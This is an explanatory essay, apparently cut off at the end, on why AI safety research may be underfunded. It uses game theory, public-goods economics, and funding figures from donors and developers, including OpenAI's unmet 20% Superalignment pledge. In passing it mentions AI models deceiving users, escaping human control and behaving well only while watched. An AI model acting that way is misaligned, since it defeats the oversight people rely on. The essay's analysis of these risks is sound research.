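# Collective action problems in AI safety research and the cost of going first

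## What is a collective action problem, and what kinds are there?

In a collective action problem, all members of a group would gain if all acted, but each does better by leaving the action to others. Countries face one over carbon emissions, and fishing fleets face one over fish stocks. Companies that build advanced AI may face one over safety. For example, two companies, Lab A and Lab B, might each worry that their models could deceive users or escape human control, and the same research would help both prevent it. That research takes money, computing power and good engineers, all of which could go into a better product instead. If Lab A pays for the work and publishes it, Lab B gets the results for free.

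*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, found the idea in roughly one paper in seven. Those papers largely agree that competition undermines safety precautions, and disagree mainly about whether cooperation between developers and states can be credible and enforceable.

### The basic terms

A public good is something that people can't be excluded from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Street lighting and national defence are standard examples. A published method for catching deception in a model comes close, since any lab can read the paper and reading it uses nothing up. But *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) points out that the research depends on scarce computing power, funding and specialists, and that intellectual property can restrict access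 to results for a while. Some safety research also makes models more capable. A better tool for reading a model's inner workings may help a lab both oversee the model and build a stronger one, which gives the lab a reason to keep the tool to itself.

Free riding means enjoying a public good without contributing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes the case where some people contribute and others don't from the case where nobody contributes and the good is never produced. The second case has no free riders, because there is no good to enjoy. So if no lab is exploiting another's safety work, the reason may be that no lab has done any.

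An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the actor. Lab B's free use of Lab A's research is a benefit of this kind, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives such spillovers as one reason to suspect that exploratory safety research is in short supply. An accident at Lab A that hurts bystanders is a cost of this kind. If an unsafe model would hurt both labs, they share an interest in preventing it and could in principle strike a deal, but they have nothing to bargain over if it would hurt only outsiders. The encyclopedia similarly argues that climate change, at the level of individuals, is something worse than a collective action problem, because the old and rich of today pass most of the cost to the young and the future poor.

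The safety tax, also called the alignment tax, is the performance, time or money a developer gives up to make a system safer. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, took these apart:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability. Suppose the safer model must answer every question twice, and keep the better answer, to match the less safe one. It then costs twice as much to run, which is a tax of 100%.
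- A development tax is the staff time, computing and human feedback that the safety work consumes. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, was 5–20% of what it had cost to develop GPT-3.
- A time-to-deployment tax is delay. For GPT-3 it was about nine months, and OpenAI later got it down to about three.

The figures are old, but the reasoning still applies. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch supplier. The tax can also be negative. Human raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to a raw GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, so the benefits of that alignment work covered its costs. The earliest use of the phrase recorded in Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* is from a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano. He saw two ways to deal with the tax, according to the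 Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax*. One is to find ways to get developers to pay it, for instance by coordinating, and the other is to make it smaller.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If the labs settle on a set of choices, we would expect it to be a Nash equilibrium.

### One research project, three games

Suppose a contribution to safety research costs a lab 3 units of profit. Whether the labs contribute depends on what a contribution achieves.

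In the first case, each contribution produces results worth 2 to each lab. In each cell below, the first number is Lab A's net payoff and the second is Lab B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Lab B pays | Lab B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A pays | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Lab A does not pay | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Lab B pays, Lab A gets 1 by paying and 2 by not paying. If Lab B does not pay, Lab A gets −1 by paying and 0 by not paying. Not paying is better by 1 either way, and the same is true for Lab B. In the only equilibrium, neither lab pays and both get 0, although both would get 1 if both paid. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting (here, not paying) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The dilemma arises from an externality. A contribution that costs 3 creates 4 of value, but only 2 of that reaches the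 lab that paid.

Now suppose the research works only if both labs contribute, perhaps because each holds half the data. If it works, it is worth 4 to each lab.

| Stag hunt | Lab B pays | Lab B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A pays | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| Lab A does not pay | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

Here there are two equilibria, one where both labs cooperate and one where neither does. In a stag hunt like this, each lab does best by matching the other's choice, so the outcome depends on trust. In the table, Lab A gets 3 for certain if it defects. If it cooperates, it gets 4 if Lab B cooperates too and 0 otherwise, so it should cooperate only if it thinks Lab B is at least 75% likely to do the same. If each lab is only 70% sure of the other, neither will cooperate, even though both would be better off if they did. By the encyclopedia's definitions, this is close to a coordination problem, like that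 of two friends who agree to meet at the cathedral and go to different ones. Their interests don't conflict, but they lack information about each other.

In the last version a single contribution is enough. Both labs gain 4 as soon as one pays, and a second payment adds nothing.

| Chicken | Lab B pays | Lab B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A pays | 1, 1 | 1, 4 |
| Lab A does not pay | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

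Now each lab would pay for the research if the other did not, but would much rather the other paid. There are two equilibria in which exactly one lab pays. This is a game of chicken, named after the drivers who speed towards each other and wait for the other to swerve. (In the textbook version, a driver who swerves alone does worse than two who both swerve. Here the payer gets 1 whether or not the other lab pays, which leaves the equilibria as they are.) There is also an equilibrium in which each lab pays with probability 1/4. The probability that neither pays is then 3/4 × 3/4, or 9/16, so more often than not the research isn't done, even though either lab would have paid for it alone.

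The encyclopedia counts chicken as a collective action problem but not as a free rider problem. That seems too strict for this version, where one lab benefits from what the other provided. In *Free-Rider Problems in the Production of Collective Goods*, the philosopher Jean Hampton objected to equating the free rider problem with the prisoner's dilemma and argued that producing collective goods involves a variety of games.

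The effect of going first depends on which game the labs are in. Suppose Lab A is the first mover, the party that pays for safety work, slows down or tries a new method before others do, while Lab B watches. In the prisoner's dilemma, Lab B keeps its money and Lab A loses 1. In the stag hunt, Lab A's payment removes Lab B's only reason for holding back, so Lab B pays and both gain. In chicken, Lab A ends up with 1 and Lab B with 4, so a lab does better to announce first, believably, that it will never pay.

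The analysis so far assumes that a lab cares only about its own payoff. But the labs sell competing products, and Lab A may count Lab B's gain as partly its own loss. Suppose each lab subtracts from its payoff some fraction *k* of the other's. In chicken, a lab that contributes alone then gets 1 − 4*k*, which is negative once *k* is above a quarter. In the stag hunt, a lab that lets the other contribute alone gets 3*k*, which is more than the 1 − *k* it would get by joining in once *k* is above a quarter. Past that fairly modest level of rivalry, both games become prisoner's dilemmas, and they stay so until *k* reaches 1 and the labs have no common interest left. Resentment can also prevent cooperation. The encyclopedia describes a "sucker effect", in which people refuse to contribute because they hate to have others free-ride on them, even when contributing would leave them better off.

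### How the contributions add up

The tables differ only in how separate contributions combine, and the economist Jack Hirshleifer classified public goods by this difference in 1983. With a summation good, the amount provided is the sum of everyone's contributions. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level. Hirshleifer's example was a low island where each citizen builds the dike on their own land, and the sea comes in wherever the dike is weakest. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. The prisoner's dilemma above involves a summation good, the stag hunt a weakest-link good and the game of chicken a best-shot good.

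Theory predicts the least free riding for weakest-link goods, where shirking also hurts the shirker, and the most for best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) strongly confirmed this. However, *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, by Barbieri and Malueg, shows that when each party knows only its own costs, weakest-link goods have several possible equilibria even if the players start out alike, and the best of these is still inefficient.

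Safety work includes all of these kinds. Blomquist and colleagues classify the joint development of safety assessment standards as a good that depends on total effort. Basic safeguards and monitoring are a weakest-link good, because unsafe development anywhere can endanger everyone, much as a disease can spread from a single country that fails to detect it. A breakthrough in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system behaves as intended, would be a best-shot good, because everyone could use it once somebody had it.

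A self-interested lab will pay for a breakthrough alone only if the breakthrough is worth more to that lab than it costs. If the breakthrough in the chicken table were worth 2 to each lab instead of 4, a lab that spent 3 on it alone would lose 1. Neither lab would pay, although the breakthrough would be worth 4 to the two together. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, came close to the view that someone will want breakthroughs enough to pay for them. It compared the technical problems of controlling a superintelligent AI to defence against asteroids, which at least one country is likely to provide out of self-interest. It expected governments in charge of AI development to make a substantial attempt at solving these problems if they were not racing.

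### The commons

The labs above failed to produce something, but a group can also ruin something it already has. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds a cow gets all of its value, but every herdsman shares the damage from grazing, so each keeps adding cows until the pasture fails. The incentives are those of a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Unlike a public good, the pasture runs down with use, since the grass one cow eats is gone.

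For AI developers, the shared resource is the amount of risk the world can absorb before there is a disaster or the public turns on the whole industry. A developer that releases a risky model keeps the revenue but bears only part of the risk. Suppose ten developers each run an independent 1% chance per year of causing an accident that would hurt them all. Each may think 1% is acceptable, but without any of them choosing it, the chance of at least one such accident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6% a year.

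The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied real commons and found that the people who use them often govern them well without state regulation or private ownership. Hardin, by contrast, thought that the logic of the commons "remorselessly generates tragedy". In one comparison of irrigation systems by Ostrom's group, 18 of the 25 run by farmers performed well. In the group's laboratory version of the problem, subjects who could talk and who chose their own system of fines earned 90% of the possible maximum. The encyclopedia lists the conditions that Ostrom thought mattered: members have reliable information about costs and benefits, depend on the resource, care about their reputation for returning favours, can communicate, can monitor and punish one another informally, and have leaders and a record of solving problems together.

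Frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest current capability, meet some of these conditions, because there are few of them and reputation matters to them. But a lab cannot easily see how much risk a rival is taking, whereas a farmer can walk over and check whether a neighbour is using too much water. A pasture also thins for years before it dies, while a catastrophic AI accident might come without such warning.

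### Three decisions

Discussions of AI safety often run together three things that a developer might do first, and the incentives differ for each.

Funding research is, in the encyclopedia's terms, a resource contribution. People give something up to create a good that would not otherwise exist, and they disagree about who should contribute.

Slowing down is another collective good, and it requires everyone to refrain from something. AI Impacts calls such goods "mutual restraint", a name borrowed from the economist Scott Barrett, whose examples include the non-use of nuclear weapons. The parties have no bill to split, but restraint is hard to enforce. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to distinguish safety research from restraint. In the model, safety research widens the range of capabilities that people can handle safely, general AI research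 pushes the frontier of capability towards the edge of that range, and restraint holds the frontier back. Restraint also affects safety research, because developers who replace their models twice as fast have half as long to use each one for that research. And research alone doesn't guarantee that anyone will apply it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers had for years predicted some of the past year's prominent AI incidents and known how to mitigate them, but market incentives were not enough to prevent them.

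The remaining decision is whether to try a new method, such as an untested way of training or monitoring a model. One lab has to run the first full-scale trial and bear the losses if it fails, while the others can use the result to decide whether the method is worth trying. This resembles the game of chicken, because one good trial may be enough, but the lab that goes first doesn't know whether its trial will succeed. Even a developer with no fear of being overtaken might prefer to wait for another lab's result.

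## Why would safety research be underfunded if everyone benefits from it?

In the prisoner's dilemma above, neither lab paid because each counted only its own share of the benefit. Projects well worth doing can go unfunded for the same reason, and the shortfall depends mainly on how much of the benefit the funder can keep.

### The right amount of research

In 1954, the economist Paul Samuelson set out the standard way to measure the shortfall. With an ordinary good such as bread, each person buys until another loaf is worth no more to them than its price. But one unit of a public good serves everybody at once, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each person. The right amount is the point where the total value of one more unit equals its cost. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls this the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis when the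 taxes that pay for the good do not distort the economy.

Suppose *N* actors, such as labs, all benefit from the same pool of safety research. Each gains 2√*S* from a total of *S* units of research, and each unit costs 1. One more unit is worth about 1/√*S* to each actor, so early results are worth more than later ones.

A self-interested actor stops paying when 1/√*S* has fallen to 1, at *S* = 1. The others are in the same position, so nobody adds anything once the total reaches 1, however many actors there are. Samuelson's condition counts everyone's benefit, so the group should continue until *N*/√*S* = 1, or *S* = *N*². The table assumes the actors split the cost equally.

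| Number of actors | Research if each acts alone | Best amount for the group | Net gain per actor, acting alone | Net gain per actor, acting together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 25 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 1.9 | 10 |

If the gains from safety research rise with the square root of the amount funded, *S*, five actors fund 4% of the research they would jointly want. Nobody knows the true shape of that curve. If the gains rose with the logarithm of *S* instead, the five would fund 20%, which is still too little.

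Funding the research by charging each actor what it says the research is worth to it would give each a reason to understate that value and let the others pay. According to Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, Samuelson thought this incentive ruined voluntary public finance as thoroughly as it ruined markets, and he offered no workable alternative. With AI, the actors may not even know what the research is worth to them, since they disagree about how likely the dangers are.

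### Why a donation may add nothing

Now suppose a foundation gives 0.4 units of research to the five labs in the example. The labs still want a total of only 1, so they cut their own spending from 1 to 0.6 and keep the money they save. The foundation would have to give more than 1 to raise the total, and by then the labs would be spending nothing. A gift of 1.5 would add only half a unit of research.

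Economists call this crowding out. The general theory goes back to Peter Warr in 1983 and to Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian in 1986. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020) reviews what followed. The central result is that moving money from one contributor to another leaves total contributions unchanged, because the one who gains gives that much more and the one who loses gives that much less. Likewise, if a government taxes contributors and spends the money on the public good, they can offset this spending by giving less.

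The foundation's gift differs slightly from this because it adds new money instead of redistributing existing money. In the example, the labs offset the whole gift only because the amount of research they want does not grow with their wealth. If they wanted more safety research as they got richer, part of the gift would add to total research spending.

The result also depends on who contributes. It no longer holds if a transfer takes more from contributors than they were giving, because they can't cut their giving below zero. The original paper, *On the private provision of public goods*, shows that large redistributions change who contributes, and so change the total. Taking money from people who give nothing can also raise the total, since they have no contributions to withdraw. It can even make those people better off. If a donor takes 1 from each of two bystanders and gives the money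 to a third party who pays for research, the bystanders gain as long as the extra research is worth more than 1 to each of them.

Other exceptions come from how people behave. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality fails when contributors allow for the effect of their own giving on prices. Barbieri and Malueg find that when contributors have private information, a gift can displace less than its own value in other contributions, exactly its value, or more. Many people also enjoy giving for its own sake, which economists call a warm glow, so they will be reluctant to stop just because the government has started.

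*An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (Andreoni, 1993) tested the theory that compulsory contributions replace voluntary ones one for one. In the experiment, 108 economics students played in groups of three, and each had seven tokens to keep or invest in a common fund. In equilibrium each student would invest three, although six each was best for the group. Some groups faced a "tax" of two tokens per student, which went into the fund. The theory predicted that these students would voluntarily add one token each, bringing their contributions back to three. Voluntary giving fell by 71.5% of the tax. In each group's last round together, when students no longer had a reason to build goodwill for future rounds, it fell by 84% of the tax.

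Displacement looks much weaker outside the laboratory. Andreoni cites estimates that each dollar of government grants reduced private giving to charities by about 5 or 28 cents, and to public radio by about 13 cents. These estimates may not apply well to AI companies. A company that answers to investors presumably gets less of a warm glow from giving than a radio listener does, so it may behave more as the theory predicts. But it may also have been spending little on shareable research to begin with, which would leave a donor little to displace.

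A donor can also subsidize each unit of research instead of giving a fixed sum. If the foundation pays half the cost of every unit, the labs pay 0.5 per unit and keep funding research until *S* = 4. The foundation spends 2 and the labs spend 2, twice what they spent before. If the foundation had given a fixed sum of 2 instead, the total would have been 2 and the labs would have paid nothing. Faias and colleagues cite a proof that small matching grants make everyone better off if everyone already contributes.

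### Large groups and large members

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) attributes the shortfall to each member receiving only a fraction of the group's gain. A member stops paying when its fraction of the benefit from another unit of the shared good would no longer cover that unit's cost. The member with the largest fraction wants the most units, and once it has bought them, nobody else has a reason to buy more. In a group of equals, each member's fraction shrinks as the group grows, so Olson concluded that large groups generally do worse than small ones.

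A larger group can do worse by falling further short of the best amount of research or by producing less research. In the example, adding a sixth lab leaves the amount of research at 1 but raises the best amount from 25 to 36. Research would decline if newcomers took their benefit from existing members. If ten labs divided the gains that five had enjoyed, each would gain only √*S*, and together they would stop at a quarter of a unit.

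Inequality among the labs reduces underfunding. Suppose one of the five labs is much bigger and gains 6√*S*, while the other four still gain 2√*S* each. The big lab pays for all the research, up to *S* = 9, and the others pay nothing. Five equal labs with the same combined stake would fund just under 2 units. But the best amount for either group is 49 units, so even the unequal group funds less than a fifth of that.

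In this example, the big lab pays the whole cost but gets only 43% of the benefit. Olson described this as a systematic "exploitation" of the great by the small. The big lab could threaten to cut its spending unless the others contribute, but Olson thought such threats were rarely credible because carrying them out would hurt the big member most.

A "privileged group" has a member with enough resources and enough at stake to provide the good whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states might play this role for AI safety, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests but also protect other countries. They add that states acting alone could provoke one another into racing and lose some of what they had gained.

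Olson argued that a voluntary group reaches the best amount only if its members share the cost of each additional unit in the same proportion as they share the benefit. Five equal labs would each pay a fifth of every unit, or 0.2, and all of them would want to continue to *S* = 25. Getting them to sign up is difficult because each lab would still prefer that the other four share the cost without it.

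### How public is safety research?

All of this assumes that safety research is a public good. Critics raised a similar objection to Samuelson's theory, saying that most of what governments provide, such as roads and hospitals, does not fit his definition of a public good because each additional user leaves less for the rest. Samuelson agreed, but replied that his model described an extreme and that most real cases fall between it and ordinary private goods.

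Safety research falls along the same range. Published methods that work on any language model are close to Samuelson's extreme. If a lab keeps a method secret, it becomes what economists call a club good, because many could use it at once but the owner can exclude them. A patch for a weakness specific to one model may be useless to anyone else even if the lab publishes it. Some safety tools are products that companies sell to other companies.

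Free riding is less likely when labs keep their research secret. A lab that keeps a method to itself has more reason to pay for the work, because it doesn't have to worry that rivals will use the method for nothing. But other labs must then repeat the work or go without it.

Even a lab that keeps all its safety research secret could spend too little on it, because other people benefit from the safety it produces. If the lab uses a secret method to prevent a catastrophe, it can't charge the people it protected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure. Companies have less reason to invest in preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of the harms fall on third parties. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, for instance, the harm to the victim does not appear in the developer's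 accounts.

The case for public money is strongest for exploratory research, where someone has to bear the whole cost before anyone knows whether the idea works. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls public grants essential for such work, but notes that nobody knows how much of the safety research we need is exploratory rather than small improvements to existing methods. It also proposes funding research through a mutual, an insurer that AI companies would jointly own. A law requiring the companies to insure themselves this way would in effect make them all members of a joint venture in safety research.

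### Safety work that sells

Safety research sometimes also benefits the company that pays for it. Economists say an activity has joint products when it yields both a public and a private benefit, and Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler built an early model of this in 1984. In the example of the five equal labs, if each unit of research also earns the lab that funds it 0.5 in extra profit, the unit's net cost to that lab falls to 0.5, and the labs keep funding research until *S* = 4. If the extra profit is 0.8, they go all the way to 25.

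If that profit comes only from customers a lab takes from its rivals, the group as a whole gains nothing from the extra sales. The best amount is then still 25, and commercial rivalry would have eliminated the underfunding completely. If the research instead creates new value that customers will pay for, the best amount also rises, to 625, and the labs again fund 4% of it.

Training on human feedback is the best-known case of safety research that became commercially valuable. People compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce more of what people prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an influential version in 2017 because they wanted to give AI systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula. OpenAI later used the method to make InstructGPT and then ChatGPT, and it became a standard part of building chatbots. By then labs had a commercial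 reason to fund it. That reason was much less clear in 2017, and a company that funded only what it expected to sell might well have rejected the research.

The market can't be relied on to fund all the safety research that is needed. Customers notice when a chatbot is rude or ignores instructions, but they are unlikely to notice whether its developer can detect a model that behaves well only while someone is watching. Cornes and Itaya (2004), in *Models with Two or More Public Goods*, show that when there are several public goods, voluntary contributions typically produce the wrong mix as well as too little overall. If only some safety work helps sell products, private money will probably skew the mix further towards the problems that customers can see.

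### Who underinvests in a supply chain?

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models these private returns. One company provides a language model, and several competing firms build products on it. The firms might be travel agencies that use the model as a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

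The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm then decides how much safety training to add, and finally the firms compete for customers. Training makes accidents rarer, though with diminishing returns. The provider's training helps every firm, but it suits each firm's task less well than training on the firm's own data, which helps only that firm.

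Competition generally leads the firms to invest *more* than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers a firm's costs, which lets it take business from the others. Tsoy's formulas imply that with five firms whose products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), a fall in one firm's costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that firm as to the industry. If the risk of accidents is inversely proportional to the amount of safety training, the firms then aim for about 50% more training than would maximise the industry's total profit.

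The provider, by contrast, trains too little, because its training benefits every customer but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees. Suppose it charges flat subscriptions and captures half of the surplus, and the value of its data to the firms grows with the square root of the amount of data. As long as the firms still do some training of their own, the provider does only about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. As a group, the firms would be willing to pay it to do more, but each bargains separately, and none wants to pay for an improvement that its competitors will also get.

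Crowding out also occurs here. When the provider does more safety training, the firms cut theirs by an equivalent amount, so overall safety does not improve until the firms have stopped safety training altogether. After that, any further effort by the provider improves overall safety.

The provider invests more when it has more bargaining power or more customers paying fees for the same training. It also invests more when it charges for subscriptions rather than per unit of text. A minimum safety standard never lowers total investment in the model, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market or persuade firms not to use AI. Fines for accidents raise investment but cut profits, while subsidies raise both at the taxpayer's expense. Shifting existing liability from the firms to the provider changes nothing, because the provider passes the cost back through its fees.

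The model covers fairly minor errors that more training data reliably reduces, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. In the basic version, the firms that deploy the AI system pay for accidents, so somebody in the market always has a reason to prevent them. The provider's underinvestment is more striking because it occurs even when customers want safety and will pay for it. But the finding that competition encourages safety may not carry over to severe risks. If an AI system escaped human control, much of the damage would fall on people who had never bought anything from the companies involved.

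### What the "global public good" label leaves out

Scientists and international bodies have begun to call AI safety a global public good. Blomquist and an international group of colleagues examine whether the term is appropriate. They think it highlights a real weakness of markets, which supports a case for public funding. They also think it gives governments a self-interested reason to cooperate and lets them borrow institutions from climate policy and public health.

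Their main worry is that calling safety a shared responsibility could make the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems look less accountable for it. This seems to be a problem with how people use the phrase more than a flaw in the theory. Samuelson's condition determines how much of a public good should be produced but not who should pay for it, so one can consistently call safety a public good and have the developers pay for most of it.

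Companies may produce less safety research if they expect to have to give the results away. Sharing can also be dangerous when the research makes models more capable. According to the paper, developers can separate some safety work from capabilities, such as testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms, but alignment research and methods for supervising very capable systems may be harder to separate. Some companies may also present ordinary capability research as safety work, a practice known as safety-washing.

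Poorer countries may also see safety rules as a barrier that rich countries put up after building their own AI industries, much as some saw limits on carbon emissions. Climate negotiators responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties but not the same ones.

The label "public good" is also vague about which good it refers to. A 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, applied it to safety protocols and verification methods. The Manhattan Declaration of the same year applied it to scientific understanding of AI. These are different goods, since governments could fund shared science generously and still have no way to check what a developer is doing.

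Finally, calling a problem "global" can encourage people to wait for a treaty they don't need. Nuclear, aviation and food safety all began with local or national rules, and international standards came later. The accident at Three Mile Island led to reforms in the United States before it influenced practice elsewhere. Blomquist and colleagues advise matching the remedy to the problem, and think that international negotiations could waste time when a single organisation can carry out the measure. For example, a developer can build a shutdown mechanism into its own systems without anyone else's agreement.

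## Who pays for safety research now, and does the pattern look like free riding?

Donors and governments pay for much of the safety research done outside AI companies, and the companies pay for their own. Nobody publishes a total, because developers don't report their safety spending in dollars and funders disagree about what counts as safety. The figures for 2025 and 2026 still give a fair idea of the proportions.

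### Donors and governments

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting new groups) in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and was on track for over $1bn in 2026. It committed $352m in August 2026.

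These are commitments, and some run for years. A $68m grant to Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, covers three years. Much of the money also goes to things other than research. The foundation's technical safety team made more than $150m of grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives estimates for eleven donors, many of them best guesses from public information.

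| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Growth in the first half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | A guess from $130m of grants so far |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Its own plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Its own plan of $20–40m |
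| Six smaller funders | about $29m | about $50m | Mixed, with no 2026 figure for two |

That adds up to roughly $550m in 2025 and $1.8bn in 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives to another. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is about $50m above the foundation's own, which shows how much the totals depend on which grants are counted. By either count, spending has grown many times over since 2020. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate from that year that the world was spending between $10m and $50m on reducing AI risk.

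The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could outspend all the others. Its stake in the company was worth about $167bn at the end of 2025, making it the largest charity in the United States by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41m that year. The recipients worked on things like job training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). In 2026 it approved $1bn of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Most of that is probably not for safety research. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the foundation's "AI resilience" programme,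 wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130m of grants. Model safety is one of the programme's four areas, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

Government budgets are smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute has put its funding at £66m a year, and Canada gave its equivalent C$50m over five years. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. If so, donors are probably giving more than governments again.

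Counting papers avoids some of these problems. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found about 30,000 articles on AI safety published between 2017 and 2022, or roughly 2% of all AI articles. But a paper that took a week counts the same as one that took a year, and the count leaves out developers' unpublished work.

### What developers spend

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, described how the company divides its computing power. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is the company's own estimate for a single week, and it leaves out salaries. Studying a finished model usually takes far less computing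 power than training a new one, so safety may well have a larger share of the staff than of the computing power.

Anthropic spent nearly $10bn on computing and infrastructure, including the cost of serving customers, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If we guess that half of this went on research and development, safety's 6% would be roughly $300m a quarter, or $1.2bn a year. So one developer may spend as much on computing for safety as Coefficient Giving gives away, though it would still spend almost sixteen times as much on the rest of its research.

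OpenAI has published no comparable share. Its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*), but that is a safety tax on running its own models and produces no research that others could use. The company also committed $1bn to cyberdefence in September 2026. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, describes AI tools, training and technical help for operators of essential services, which are useful but aren't safety research.

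Outsiders can't check any of these numbers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log everything its chips do and publish an audited breakdown, which would at least let outsiders compare the companies.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that can take computing for safety research from customers or from capability research, under a regulator that limits how much customers lose. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving computing from customers to safety early on cuts it to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research does less than one percentage point better. Gan models only one lab, but the result matters for a race too, because a lab that takes the computing from its customers loses revenue without delaying its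 next model.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for safety research in July 2023. It set up a "Superalignment" team under Jan Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it would give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

The wording limited the promise to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023. Josh You finds that OpenAI's spending on computing has roughly tripled each year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, the promised amount would be about 7% of the total a year later and less than 1% by 2026. OpenAI also never published a schedule, so it could have kept the promise while leaving most of the computing until the fourth year.

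Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its remaining researchers to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". Within days, *Fortune* reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI may have used some of the promised computing for safety work elsewhere in the company, but it has not published figures that would show whether it did. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, Superalignment was the first of four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in about two years.

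I don't think this is a simple case of free riding, because there is no sign that OpenAI cut the team's computing in the expectation that Anthropic or Google would do the work. The team lost the chips to other uses within OpenAI. But competition was part of what made those uses so valuable, and most of the benefits of solving alignment would have gone to people outside the company. The pledge also had no outside check, so breaking it had few consequences for the company.

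### Does it look like free riding?

If free riding explains the pattern, developers should pay for safety work whose benefits they can keep and leave the rest to others. The figures mostly fit this prediction. OpenAI accepts a 20% overhead to monitor its own models, while it contributed £5.6m to the largest shared fund for alignment research, described below. The main exception is that developers publish a good deal of their safety research. Publishing helps them recruit and improves their reputation, but it also gives rivals the results.

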